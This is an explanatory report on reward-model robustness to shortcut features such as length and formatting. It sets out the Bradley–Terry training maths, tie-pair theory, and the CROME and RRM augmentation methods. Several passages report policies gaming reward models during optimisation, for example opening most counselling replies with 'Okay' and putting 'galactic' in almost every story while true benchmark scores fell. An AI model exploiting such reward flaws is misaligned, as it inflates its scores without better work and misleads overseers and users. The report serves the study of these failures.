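# Do reward models trained to ignore shortcuts also ignore shortcuts they have never seen?

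## Reward models, shortcut features and what counts as an unseen one

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a language model's reply and outputs a single number, meant to track how good people would judge the reply to be. Developers build reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good essay or tactful advice, but most people can say which of two attempts is better. Developers then use the scores to train the language model, in the procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

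Reward models tend to go wrong by rewarding properties that accompany preferred answers without making them better. This report calls such a property a shortcut feature, or shortcut; research papers mostly call it "spurious". For example, preferred answers in the training data tend to be longer than rejected ones, so a model that simply rewards length will look accurate as long as length and quality go together. A quality feature ("causal" or "core" in the papers) is a property, such as accuracy or relevance, that does make an answer better. Several training methods now try to make reward models ignore shortcuts that nobody has listed in advance, but it is still unclear how far that protection extends.

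### Training on preference pairs

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Labellers usually see just two candidates at a time, according to *RewardBench* (2024), the paper behind a widely used test of whether reward models pick the better answer. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard recipe. Take a language model, add one small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a score, and fit the scores to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answer A1 has score s1 and answer A2 has score s2, then

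P(A1 beats A2) = σ(s1 − s2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A1 scores 2 and A2 scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller chooses A1. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, since only the difference counts, and equal scores give 50%. Training lowers the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected). The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the labeller chose A1 and 1.31 if the labeller chose A2. In the second case, the update is stronger and raises A2's score relative to A1's.

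The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning does change the language model, which is then called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the usual objective as the expected score minus τ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved, and τ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that change. In GRPO, a common current variant, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

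Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to preference pairs without a separate reward model, using the policy's own probabilities as an implicit score. Its loss has the same form as the one above, so the policy can learn the same shortcuts. A reward model may still be used to label the training data. In the conference version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new answers, labelled them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the labelled data.

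Developers have largely moved to automatic checks for tasks where a program can verify the answer, such as mathematics and coding. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference reward models remain valuable for open-ended work such as counselling and fiction, where quality is hard to verify or even to describe in a list of criteria.

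### How length and formatting become shortcuts

Suppose the prompt is "What is the boiling point of water at sea level in Fahrenheit?" One answer gives 212 °F in bold, with two bullet points on altitude. The other reads "About 200 °F." The labeller picks the first.

A crude scoring rule could give a point for the correct number, or for being the longer, formatted answer. On this pair, both rules produce a difference of 1, a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31, so training on it favours neither. The rules disagree when the correct answer is a bare "212 °F" and the wrong one is a tidy formatted paragraph. In that case, the accuracy rule gives the correct answer a 73% chance and the length rule gives it 27%.

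A preference label records which answer won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley–Terry training is weak because its objective does not capture which dimensions of the answer decided the preference, so the model falls back on patterns across the dataset. Those patterns favour length. According to earlier work cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), the longer answer is chosen 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets. Reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

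Wang and colleagues also measured this harm in their own reward model, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B and trained on an open preference dataset. They tested it on RM-Bench, which has every answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Correct and incorrect answers are compared in all nine combinations of styles. The reward model picked the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer had the richer style and 70.6% when the styles matched. When the wrong answer had the richer style, accuracy fell to 42.4%, below the 50% expected by chance.

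### The assumption behind the remedies

Calling length a shortcut assumes that length does not itself make an answer better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents CROME, a training method that adds constructed pairs to the preference data. The paper's first version writes the assumption as R* = f*(Q, C(A)), where R* is the true reward for an answer A to a prompt Q, and C(A) is the answer's quality features. Under this assumption, once the prompt and the quality features are fixed, the answer's length, layout and tone carry no further information about how good it is.

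They add a stability condition, which says that if the whole process of writing and labelling answers is repeated with different writers and labellers, the relation between quality features and reward stays the same, though correlations that involve shortcuts may change. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, describe a similar idea as an intervention. If the shortcut features are changed and the quality features are held fixed, human preferences stay the same. A reward model has invariance if its scores also stay the same under this intervention.

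Both halves are needed. The first makes it possible to target shortcuts without listing them, because everything outside the quality features should be ignored. The second explains why ignoring them is worthwhile. If length always went with quality, a model that relied on length would do no harm. Moya and colleagues' theory likewise predicts damage only where the shortcut's statistics differ between training and use, which is a case of distribution shift.

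The assumption is a simplification, partly because whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the prompt. An example prompt in the CROME paper asks for a table of two causes of global warming, so layout is part of the task there. Length is also partly informative, since a fuller answer is often better. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, stress that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features are shortcuts. This is the boiling-point problem at the scale of a dataset.

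Moya and colleagues accept that shortcuts may well influence annotators. They count a feature as spurious because it should not determine the policy's behaviour, so the designer partly decides which features are spurious. In the 2026 version of the CROME paper, Srivastava and colleagues call their causal model conceptual and use criteria from a language model in place of the true quality features. If those criteria are wrong, the reward model is trained to ignore the wrong features.

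### Four degrees of novelty

The most relevant remedies here use augmentation, which means adding constructed examples to the training data. The most important of these examples are neutral pairs, or ties, in which two answers are labelled as equally good. The model should learn from each pair to ignore whatever differs between the answers. A shortcut is covered if it varies within at least some of the added pairs, and uncovered otherwise.

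Training can cover a shortcut that nobody has named. CROME pairs two existing answers with an unrelated question, for which both are equally useless. The answers may differ in length, tone and layout at once, and nobody has to list these features beforehand. So a method can be "robust to unknown shortcuts" even if it has only been tested on shortcuts that its training covered.

The papers share no scale for how new a shortcut is, so this report compares their results using its own four degrees of newness, described below.

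At the first degree, the shortcut is known and only its correlation with quality changes, either weakening or reversing. Moya and colleagues tested this with synthetic data about hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, lobby size and three other attributes were only correlated with the better hotel in the training data. A language model trained with ordinary DPO chose correctly 92% of the time on data like its training data, 74% when the correlation was suppressed and 64% when it was reversed.

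The RM-Bench figures also belong at this degree. So does a check by Srivastava and colleagues on RewardBench pairs whose correct answer was at least 20 tokens (word pieces) shorter than the wrong one. An ordinary reward model got 65% of these pairs right, and a CROME model got 83%. This is a large gain on a shortcut that CROME's neutral pairs cover.

The second degree is a new variant of a known kind of edit. For example, a reward model might be trained on paraphrases and then tested on text that has been machine-translated into another language and back. Both edits change word choice and phrasing. Results on reWordBench, a version of RewardBench with edits that should not change the ranking, fall at this degree or the next, depending on what the training pairs contained.

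At the third degree, none of the added neutral pairs varied the feature. Suppose preferred answers in the original data often cite a journal article, and no neutral pair contains a citation. In a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of features, a pair affects a weight in proportion to how much its two answers differ in that feature. That difference is zero in every neutral pair, so the neutral pairs do not directly affect the weight for citations, however many there are. Moya and colleagues' theory has this general form, with ties restraining the model only along the features in which the tied answers differ. Real reward models are not linear, and a network might represent citations together with something that the pairs did vary, in which case the pairs could also give some protection against the citation shortcut. We cannot determine from the linear theory whether this happens.

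The fourth degree is a shortcut that a policy finds by optimising against the reward model. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, using only a reward model's score as feedback. In clinical counselling, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost all the stories came to include the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and probably no one would have listed that word as a bias to test for. The reward scores kept climbing while performance on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for writing.

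The counselling case is also hard to classify as either a quality feature or a shortcut. Baldo and colleagues point out that one reply beginning with "Okay" is harmless, and that the problem is most replies beginning that way. A labeller who compares two individual answers has no way to register that.

Optimisation finds such features because it reaches answers that are rare in ordinary data. If 1% of a policy's answers have some odd feature that the reward model overrates, a batch of 32 contains at least one such answer about 28% of the time, and best-of-N will tend to pick it. Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the policy's answer probabilities. At the exact optimum of the objective above, an extra half point of score multiplies an answer's relative probability by e^(0.5/τ), which is about 148 when τ is 0.1.

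### Why success does not carry over

Success requires different things at each degree of novelty. Wang and colleagues raised their reward model's accuracy on the hardest RM-Bench split from 42.4% to 56.6% by reweighting the training pairs to target RM-Bench's own splits. That is real progress on length and Markdown. But the method can target only biases that some benchmark measures, and the result doesn't show how the model would handle a new kind of edit. Similarly, a model could pass on new variants of a known shortcut by learning a narrow lesson, such as "ignore word choice", that wouldn't help with citations.

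It is hardest to infer from a fixed test what will happen during optimisation, because a policy in training samples different answers from those in the test. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, for corrections that target a single bias, scores on a fixed test set do not determine the outcome of optimisation. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy and agree on every score computable from a fixed test set, even for a tester who knows the true quality of each answer. After optimisation, one case is a clean success, and another improves quality but drifts towards a different shortcut. Quality fails to improve in the other two, in one because a new shortcut has replaced the old one and in the other because the correction overshot. Accuracy on RewardBench or RM-Bench therefore cannot distinguish these cases. In a training run by the same group, a length penalty shortened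 the answers as intended but left the policy overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

The degrees are not strictly ordered. The fourth is defined by how a shortcut is found, through optimising a policy against the reward model, and the shortcut can be of any kind. The policy may well exploit a well-known feature such as length. A reward model could in principle ignore a feature that no added pair varied, yet still be exploited through one that many pairs did vary, if its scores still depended partly on that feature.

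### The question as the CROME authors left it

In Appendix A of the June 2025 version, Srivastava and colleagues wrote that CROME's ability to generalise to entirely new types of shortcut, drastically different from anything the augmentation had covered even implicitly, "remains an empirical question". They expected the breadth and nature of the neutral pairs to play a role, and added that for extreme cases "continuous adaptation or more abstract invariance learning might be needed". Entirely new types of shortcut belong to the third degree almost by definition, and shortcuts found by optimisation can also belong to it.

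The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 replaces that paragraph with a shorter one on continual learning (training on data that keep changing). Srivastava and colleagues now say that datasets evolve and that training may not extend easily to new real-world setups, but this does not answer the earlier question. They still plan to explore the boundaries of generalisation against "emergent spurious correlations".

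## Why training on tied pairs weakens shortcuts nobody has named

Moya and colleagues give the fullest theory of training on neutral pairs, which they call tie training. They develop it for DPO and show that, in their linear setting, the usual reward-model loss is a special case with β set to 1 and starting weights of zero. Their theory explains how a tied pair can weaken a shortcut that nobody has thought of, and gives the condition under which it fails to do so.

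### How shortcuts gain weight

The theory describes each answer by a list of numbers φ, some for quality features and the rest for shortcut features. For a preference pair, Δφ is the chosen answer's list minus the rejected answer's. The model has one weight per feature, and θ is how much training has changed each weight. The model gives the observed label a probability of σ(βθ·Δφ), where θ·Δφ is the weighted sum of the differences and the constant β sets how closely DPO keeps the policy to its starting point.

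Two averages over the training pairs determine the final weights. The first, μ, is the average of Δφ, or how much more of each feature the chosen answers have on average. The second, Σ, is a table of the average products of feature differences. Its diagonal entries (the second moments) are the average squared differences in each feature, and its other entries (the cross-moments) show whether two features tend to differ in the same direction.

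As long as βθ·Δφ stays near zero, the curve σ(z) is close to the straight line 1/2 + z/4. With the line in place of the curve, the slope of the average loss is −(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ, and training settles where that slope is zero:

Σθ = (2/β)μ.

At the first step θ is zero, so training moves every weight in proportion to μ. If chosen answers have more of a shortcut, that shortcut therefore gains weight immediately. The second term grows along with the weights and eventually balances the first.

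Take one quality feature and one shortcut, both with second moment 1, and write ρ for their cross-moment. Up to the factor 2/β, the solution for the shortcut is

shortcut weight = (μs − ρμc) / (1 − ρ²),

where μc and μs are the average differences in the quality feature and the shortcut. Moya and colleagues identify two routes here. One is mean bias: with ρ at zero, the shortcut's weight is simply μs, so a feature that chosen answers have more of gets a positive weight. The other is leakage through correlation. Suppose chosen answers are no longer than rejected ones on average (μs = 0), but bigger gaps in quality go with bigger gaps in length (ρ = 0.5, with μc = 0.5). Length then gets a weight of −0.33, while quality gets 0.67 instead of the 0.5 it would have alone. So reliance on a shortcut can also take the form of a penalty.

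The two routes in this formula can cancel, so Moya and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 shows only that shortcuts "generically" receive some weight, meaning in all cases except those where the terms cancel exactly. One important exception arises when labellers choose by quality alone, with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry formula, and the model's quality features capture everything the labellers respond to. An exact fit to unlimited data then recovers the labellers' own weights, which are zero on every shortcut, however strongly the shortcuts correlate with quality. A shortcut therefore usually needs more than a correlation with quality to keep its weight. Labellers may partly like the feature itself, or the model may measure quality imperfectly, so that the shortcut supplies some of the missing information.

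Even in the benign case, training may stop too early. Moya and colleagues trained a linear model on labels that depended only on quality. The shortcut weights rose past the level that the formulas predicted, then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to score differences that had grown too large for the straight-line approximation.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

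Neither μ nor Σ depends on the number of pairs. With more pairs from the same source, the estimates of both become more precise, and the fitted weights move closer to the same solution, which still includes the shortcuts.

Theorem 5.3 uses this to bound the loss in use. The bound has two parts. The estimation error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs, but the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the data the model is later used on does not shrink as pairs are added. To first order, a change in the shortcuts' averages changes the objective by β/2 times the shortcut weights times that change. If the shortcuts' correlation with quality disappears, they stop helping on average but still add noise to the scores. If the correlation reverses, they hurt by as much as they previously helped.

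In a linear test with five quality and five shortcut features, Moya and colleagues increased the training set from 200 to 50,000 pairs. Accuracy rose slightly on data like the training data. On data where the shortcuts' correlation with quality was reversed, accuracy levelled off just below the 50% expected from guessing.

### What a tied pair does to the weights

A tie is a pair with equal quality features and different shortcut features. Moya and colleagues pick the winner of each tie at random and add the tie to the training data as an ordinary preference pair, without changing the loss.

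Random labels on tied pairs train the model to give both answers the same score. Suppose the model scores A one point above B, with β at 1. As in the earlier example, the loss is 0.31 or 1.31, depending on the label, for an average of 0.81. Equal scores would lower the loss to 0.69 whichever label came up. A label for B pushes the scores together with a strength of 0.73, while a label for A pushes them apart with a strength of only 0.27. Once the scores are equal, the pushes cancel on average.

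A and B have the same quality features, so only the shortcut weights contribute to the gap between their scores, and training can close that gap only by changing those weights. *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), gives the exact form of this change. Its direction is along the difference between the two answers' shortcut features, and its size depends on the gap between their scores. A tied pair that the model already scores equally therefore has no effect, which is why the paper examines ways to select the useful pairs.

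Now mix the two kinds of data, with a fraction α of ordinary preference pairs and 1 − α of ties. Random labels mean that the ties add nothing to μ, while equal quality means that they add to Σ only among the shortcuts. The weights settle at

θ_mix = (2α/β) Σ_mix⁻¹ μ, where Σ_mix = αΣ + (1 − α)Σ_tie.

Dividing through by α gives the solution for the original data, but with ((1 − α)/α)Σ_tie added to Σ. In statistics, this added term is called a ridge penalty. It discourages large weights, and here it applies only to the shortcut weights.

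Corollary 6.3 gives the size of the effect in a simple case, where the shortcuts are uncorrelated with one another, all have second moment λ0 in the ordinary pairs and all have second moment σ² in the ties. (This σ² is a variance and has nothing to do with the function σ.) Under a stability assumption discussed below, the length of the shortcut weight vector shrinks at least to the fraction

αλ0 / (αλ0 + (1 − α)σ²).

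With α = 0.75 and σ²/λ0 = 5, this is 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25) = 0.375. It is 0.64 with 10% ties and 0.17 with 50%. Moya and colleagues checked the formula on linear models trained on 8,000 pairs, and the measured reductions followed it closely. In a related test, the quality weights also moved towards the values they would have had if the model had never seen the shortcuts. At the highest share of ties, the distance to those values shrank by about four fifths.

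The shortcut weights shrink but do not reach zero, because the ordinary pairs still contain the bias that produced the shortcuts. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, try to cancel the bias instead. They train a model to recall facts, using a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. A second language model finds the pairs whose answers agree on the facts and differ only in style. Training then reverses the preference in those pairs, weighted to offset the average style difference in the other pairs. On a reading-comprehension test, this raised accuracy from 56.2% to 59.2%, while ordinary DPO reached at most 56.5%. Unlike random labels, this method assumes that the style difference is about the same in every pair. Yamamoto and Kawahara have not compared the two methods directly.

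### Ties press only on what they vary

The penalty is proportional to Σ_tie, so it falls only on shortcuts that the tied pairs cover, whether or not anyone has named them. An AI system could be tracking far more shortcuts than anyone could list. The paper's accompanying blog post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026), therefore recommends general diversity across tied pairs.

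The same post compares ties with a more direct correction, in which the truly better answer always has less of the shortcut. Each such pair reduces the shortcut's weight more than a tie does, but building one requires naming and measuring the shortcut first. This correction also has no natural stopping point, so too many of these pairs can make the model penalize the shortcut.

An uncovered shortcut, like the journal citations in the earlier example, has only zeros in its row of Σ_tie, so it gets no penalty. Moya and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that when the ties vary in only some directions, the ordinary preference data alone determines what the model learns in the other directions.

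Tied pairs can vary every feature and still leave some directions unpenalised. Suppose every tie pairs a long answer with bullet points against a short one without them, and the differences in length and bullet count are always in the same proportion. The ties then penalise only a weighted sum of the length and bullet weights, so a positive weight on length and a negative one on bullets can survive if the two cancel within the tied pairs. To constrain both weights, some ties have to vary length without bullets or vary the two in a different proportion.

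### A worked example with three features

The following example is original to this report and is calculated from Moya and colleagues' formula. It has one quality feature and two shortcuts, A and B. All second moments are 1, all cross-moments are 0.5, and μ = (0.5, 0.4, 0.4). The example compares training without ties, with "narrow" ties that vary only A (variance 5), and with "broad" ties that vary A and B independently (variance 2.5 each). Ties make up a quarter of the data in the last two cases, so α = 0.75.

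Without ties, the equations are:

- quality + 0.5A + 0.5B = 0.5
- 0.5 quality + A + 0.5B = 0.4
- 0.5 quality + 0.5A + B = 0.4

Narrow ties change only the coefficient of A in the second equation, from 1 to 1 + 5/3 = 2.67. Broad ties raise the coefficient of A in the second equation and of B in the third to 1.83. Up to the factor 2/β, the solutions are:

| Training data | Quality weight | Weight on A | Weight on B |
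|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Narrow ties (A only) | 0.386 | 0.043 | 0.186 |
| Broad ties (A and B) | 0.418 | 0.082 | 0.082 |

Narrow ties cut the weight on A by more than two thirds but raise the weight on B by about a quarter. The increase follows from the third equation, which is unchanged because no tie varies B, and which can be written as B = 0.4 − 0.5 quality − 0.5A. Both shortcuts help predict the same labels, so when the weight on A falls, the features correlated with A take on part of its role in prediction. Here quality and B each gain 0.036, because nothing in the data indicates which of them should replace A.

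The next table shows the mean margin on the same scale, which is the chosen answer's average score minus the rejected answer's. Reversing a shortcut means changing its entry in μ from 0.4 to −0.4.

| Training data | Nothing changes | A reverses | B reverses | Both reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.295 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 |
| Narrow ties (A only) | 0.284 | 0.250 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| Broad ties (A and B) | 0.275 | 0.209 | 0.209 | 0.144 |

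If B reverses, the model's margin is 0.175 with no ties. Narrow ties lower it to 0.136, and broad ties raise it to 0.209. But a developer who tested only the reversal of A would see margins of 0.250 for narrow ties and 0.209 for broad ones, and would choose narrow ties even though they do worse on B.

An uncovered shortcut can also lose weight. If A and B have a cross-moment of zero and everything else stays the same, narrow ties reduce the weight on B from 0.300 to 0.229. B then does not directly make up for the reduced weight on A, and the larger weight on quality leaves less for B to explain. So even in a linear model, ties affect shortcuts they never vary, and whether they raise or lower the weight on those shortcuts depends on correlations that developers usually don't know.

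### What Theorem 6.2 guarantees

Theorem 6.2 is Moya and colleagues' main result on ties, which they summarise as ties shrinking reliance on shortcuts. The theorem bounds a weighted norm of all the shortcut weights together, so the rise in B's weight doesn't contradict it. Roughly, that norm measures how much the shortcuts as a group move the scores.

In the example, the group's contribution, measured by its squared norm on the original data, falls from 0.068 without ties to 0.044 with narrow ties and 0.020 with broad ties. A large reduction in A outweighs the increase in B, which the theorem allows.

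The second part of the theorem concerns shifts between training and use. If there is only one shortcut and ties do not strengthen the pull towards it, they cannot increase the first-order damage from a shift. With several shortcuts, the theorem only keeps the damage below a ceiling, the worst that any shift of the same size could have done to the model trained without ties. When B reverses in the example, the margin falls by 0.120 without ties and by 0.149 with narrow ties. Narrow ties therefore make this shift more harmful, but the theorem still holds because the fall is below the ceiling of 0.240.

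Both parts rely on the paper's Assumption D.2. Adding ties changes how much the shortcuts and the quality features each contribute to fitting the labels, and the assumption is that this change does not strengthen the overall pull towards the shortcuts. The example satisfies this assumption. Moya and colleagues describe it as ruling out adversarial choices of ties, but it does not hold automatically. Calculations in *Selective Tie Learning* show that a single tie can raise total reliance on shortcuts once the other weights have adjusted.

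### The experiments

Linear models meet the theory's assumptions by design, so Moya and colleagues also tested a small neural network and a language model.

The neural network experiment used artificial items, each with a hidden quality score, ten features that reflected the score and eleven shortcut features that were only correlated with it. A fixed random network mixed all the features together, so the model being trained never received the two groups separately. Each tie paired an item with a copy whose shortcut values had the opposite sign.

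Without ties, accuracy was about 0.25 when the correlations reversed, well below chance, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 0.7. Ties helped little when the training set was small, probably because ordinary estimation error dominated. Some reliance on the shortcuts remained even with ties, since the accuracy gap between pairs where the shortcuts agreed with quality and pairs where they opposed it fell only from about 0.7 to 0.45.

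The language-model test used the hotel task described earlier, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and 5,000 ordinary preference pairs. In training, the shortcuts tracked each hotel's true value almost perfectly. To make each tie, Moya and colleagues paired two hotels of nearly equal value, gave one the most favourable shortcut values and the other the least favourable, and chose the winner at random. Ties made up 30% of the training data.

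| Training | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

In a separate series of runs, training with 10% ties raised accuracy under reversal by 11.4 points from 64.1%, and 50% ties raised it to 86.4%. According to the accompanying post, the extra data the tie-trained models saw is unlikely to explain the gain. More ordinary pairs had not helped the neural network at all, and the same number of ties with less contrast in their shortcuts helped the language model less.

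Curiously, the tie-trained model did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed. A small leftover shortcut weight could explain this. In the reversed test, shortcut values still depend on a hotel's value, so two hotels that are close in value also have similar shortcut values, and a small weight rarely changes which one wins. When the correlation is removed, two such hotels can have very different lobbies and building ages, so even a small weight can change the winner.

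Both experiments tested only shortcuts that varied within the tied pairs. In the neural network experiment, the test reversed the same features that the tied pairs flipped. In the hotel task, the tied pairs moved all the shortcuts together from best to worst, and the reversed test also moved them together. The results are strong for the first degree of novelty, where a known shortcut's correlation with quality changes. Neither experiment left a shortcut out of the tied pairs and then tested it, so the prediction about uncovered shortcuts rests on the linear theory.

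### Ties from fallible judges

Tie training needs pairs of answers that are equally good. In the online discussion of the post, one reader asked how this could help distinguish good answers from answers that only look good to a fallible human judge. If the judge can't tell the two apart, nobody can collect pairs that are equal in actual quality.

According to the reply, tie training does not solve this problem. It addresses the case where the labels are right and the model still learns the wrong feature. If developers can find pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in how good they look, training on those ties will reduce the weight the model gives to looking good. Such pairs may be hard to find in some domains.

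Another reader suggested a partial solution. Suppose the original labels came from quick judgments, and slower, more careful judgments are available for a smaller set. Pairs that tie under careful judgment will be roughly equal in real quality, but a hurried judge would still rate the two responses differently in many of them. The authors agreed, and added that such ties cannot make a model better than the careful judge. The ties can only reduce the model's reliance on whatever misled the hurried judge, and on any other shortcuts that happen to differ between the paired responses.

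The linear model makes that limit fairly precise. A judge might treat 100 extra words as making up for one factual error. The pairs this judge calls tied will then include some where one answer is 100 words longer but has one more error. To score those pairs equally, the model must give length the same weight relative to errors as the judge does. Training on these ties then pulls the length weight towards the judge's bias and away from zero.

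Imprecise ties are a smaller problem when the differences in quality are unrelated to the shortcuts. Moya and colleagues tested near-ties of this kind, in which quality differences had a variance of 0.1, compared with 5 for the shortcuts. At α = 0.75, this adds a penalty of only 0.03 on quality, compared with 1.67 on the shortcuts, and the method still worked. But a biased judge, such as one who consistently prefers longer answers, makes the quality differences depend on the shortcuts, and the test didn't cover that case.

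### Where the linear picture may fail

Replacing σ with a straight line is accurate to within 0.02 when βθ·Δφ is between −1 and 1, and to within 0.12 when it is between −2 and 2. Beyond that, the curve flattens and the formula underestimates how much weight the shortcuts gain, so the simple formulas no longer give reliable magnitudes. Moya and colleagues restored the match in some of their linear tests by correcting for the flattening.

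A more basic assumption is that the features stay fixed and training changes only their weights. This is true of a linear model, but training a language model can also change how it represents an answer or which properties it computes. The accompanying post calls the linear picture "wrong-but-useful" and argues that it may be roughly right for light fine-tuning, because language models often seem to represent features as directions in their internal state, and reweighting existing features may be the easiest way to reduce the loss. The experiments fit that view, but they establish only that ties reduce reliance on covered shortcuts.

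The theory also leaves open how to build the ties, and Moya and colleagues outline three ways. If developers know the shortcut, they can alter it directly, as in the hotel task. If they have a list of suspected shortcuts, such as verbosity and formatting, they can rewrite answers to vary each one while keeping the content. If they have no list, they can pair answers across prompts so that many features differ at once, as in CROME's pairs of answers to an unrelated question.

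## How RRM and CROME build training pairs without naming the shortcuts

The easiest way to get neutral pairs that vary many features at once is to reuse answers developers already have. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) build such pairs by moving answers between prompts. CROME does the same and adds answers that a language model has rewritten.

### RRM's mixed pairs

Liu and colleagues base RRM, short for "robust reward model", on a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The prompt and the two answers determine a contextual signal S, which is how much better one answer serves that prompt. The two answers alone determine an artifact A, which covers features such as length, bold type and stock openings. Either S or A may influence the preference label C, and the aim is a reward model that behaves as if no arrow ran from A to C.

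Ordinary preference data is not always enough to tell whether that arrow exists, which is the boiling-point problem again. The answers in this data are also always on topic, so a reward model can do well while ignoring the prompt.

RRM breaks the match between prompts and answers. For each example, the procedure picks two other examples by shuffling the dataset twice, and adds their four answers to the example's own two. Under the example's prompt, these six answers form 15 pairs, one of which is the original. Two rules label the other 14:

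- In the eight pairs with one of the example's own answers and one foreign answer, the example's own answer wins, even if labellers rejected it originally.
- The six pairs with two foreign answers are ties.

Because of the shuffling, every answer in the dataset wins four comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. Any feature that depends only on the answer, including one nobody has thought of, is therefore equally common among winners and losers. In the linear theory, the eight win-or-lose pairs add nothing to μ for such a feature. Whether the answer fits the prompt does predict the winner.

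Many of these pairs are too easy to teach the model anything, so Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept those where its probability missed the target by at least 0.2. The target is 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, so they kept a tie only if the ordinary model gave one of the two answers at least a 70% chance of winning. A preference that strong between two off-topic answers suggests a shortcut, so the filter finds useful ties without anyone naming the shortcut. They kept about a third of the screened pairs, and the training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

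In 2024, RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on Chat Hard, the benchmark's trickier conversations, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on Reasoning. RRM later became the baseline for CROME.

The ties contributed little to RRM's results. Liu and colleagues used their reward models to label data for DPO, then measured how often the resulting policies beat GPT-4, correcting for length. The win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model, 52.5% with RRM and 51.7% with RRM minus its ties. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the score was 8.31 with RRM and 8.44 without the ties. RRM's results therefore support pairing relevant answers with irrelevant ones more than they support using neutral pairs.

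Liu and colleagues also planted a shortcut by adding the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers. They then added the same opening to some of a language model's answers and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM picked answers with the planted opening less often than the ordinary model did. The method doesn't name that opening, but the mixed pairs included it, so RRM succeeded on an unnamed shortcut that its training covered.

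### What mixing cannot reach

RRM's graph defines an artifact as something independent of the prompt, which leaves out shortcuts that involve the prompt, such as agreeing with an opinion the user has stated or repeating the question's wording. Mixed pairs may even strengthen the habit of repeating the wording, because the prompt's own answer always wins and repeats that wording far more often than an answer taken from another prompt does.

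The reverse problem concerns quality features that don't depend on the prompt. Liu and colleagues give the example of safety. Under their rules, a safe and an unsafe answer tie if both were written for other prompts, and an unsafe answer to the right prompt can beat a safe answer to the wrong one. They suggest screening the pairs with a safety model but leave this to future work. Even without screening, the Safety score rose from 78.5% to 83.9% in their main experiment, though it stayed flat with a smaller base model.

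Training on mixed pairs also does little to help a reward model choose between two relevant answers, because the off-topic answer is easy to spot. CROME's rewritten answers are meant to address this problem.

### CROME's pipeline on one question

Srivastava and colleagues began with about 60,000 preference pairs. Their "oracle", Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplied the quality criteria and wrote the new answers.

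One of their examples is the request, mentioned earlier, for a table of two causes of global warming. The chosen answer is a table that covers greenhouse gases and land use and explains how each warms the planet. The rejected answer has a similar table with less explanation and ends by referring to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist.

The oracle reads the question and both answers, then lists five weighted criteria: accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). For each criterion, it then lists five concrete things that raise or lower it.

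The oracle writes five worse versions of the chosen answer and five better versions of the rejected answer, changing one criterion in each. In the less accurate version, greenhouse gases make "the sky brighter". The less complete version leaves the description column empty, and the version with worse formatting turns the table into running text. Each rewrite forms a preference pair with the answer it came from, labeled according to whether the edit was meant to make the answer better or worse.

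The oracle then checks whether each rewrite changed its criterion and nothing else. Nine of the ten passed. The more concise version of the rejected answer failed because it had lost the table's header row.

CROME also creates ties by taking two answers to the same question, either an original pair or an answer and its rewrite, and attaching them to an unrelated question. In another of the paper's examples, two answers about a Renaissance comedy are attached to a question about RS232 and RS485, two serial communication standards. The full climate table and the emptied one would be equally useless as answers to that question, so they would also count as a tie.

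Emptying the description column also makes the answer much shorter, so training on the completeness pair rewards length as well as completeness. Reusing the same two answers as a tie under the serial-communication question is supposed to cancel the reward for length.

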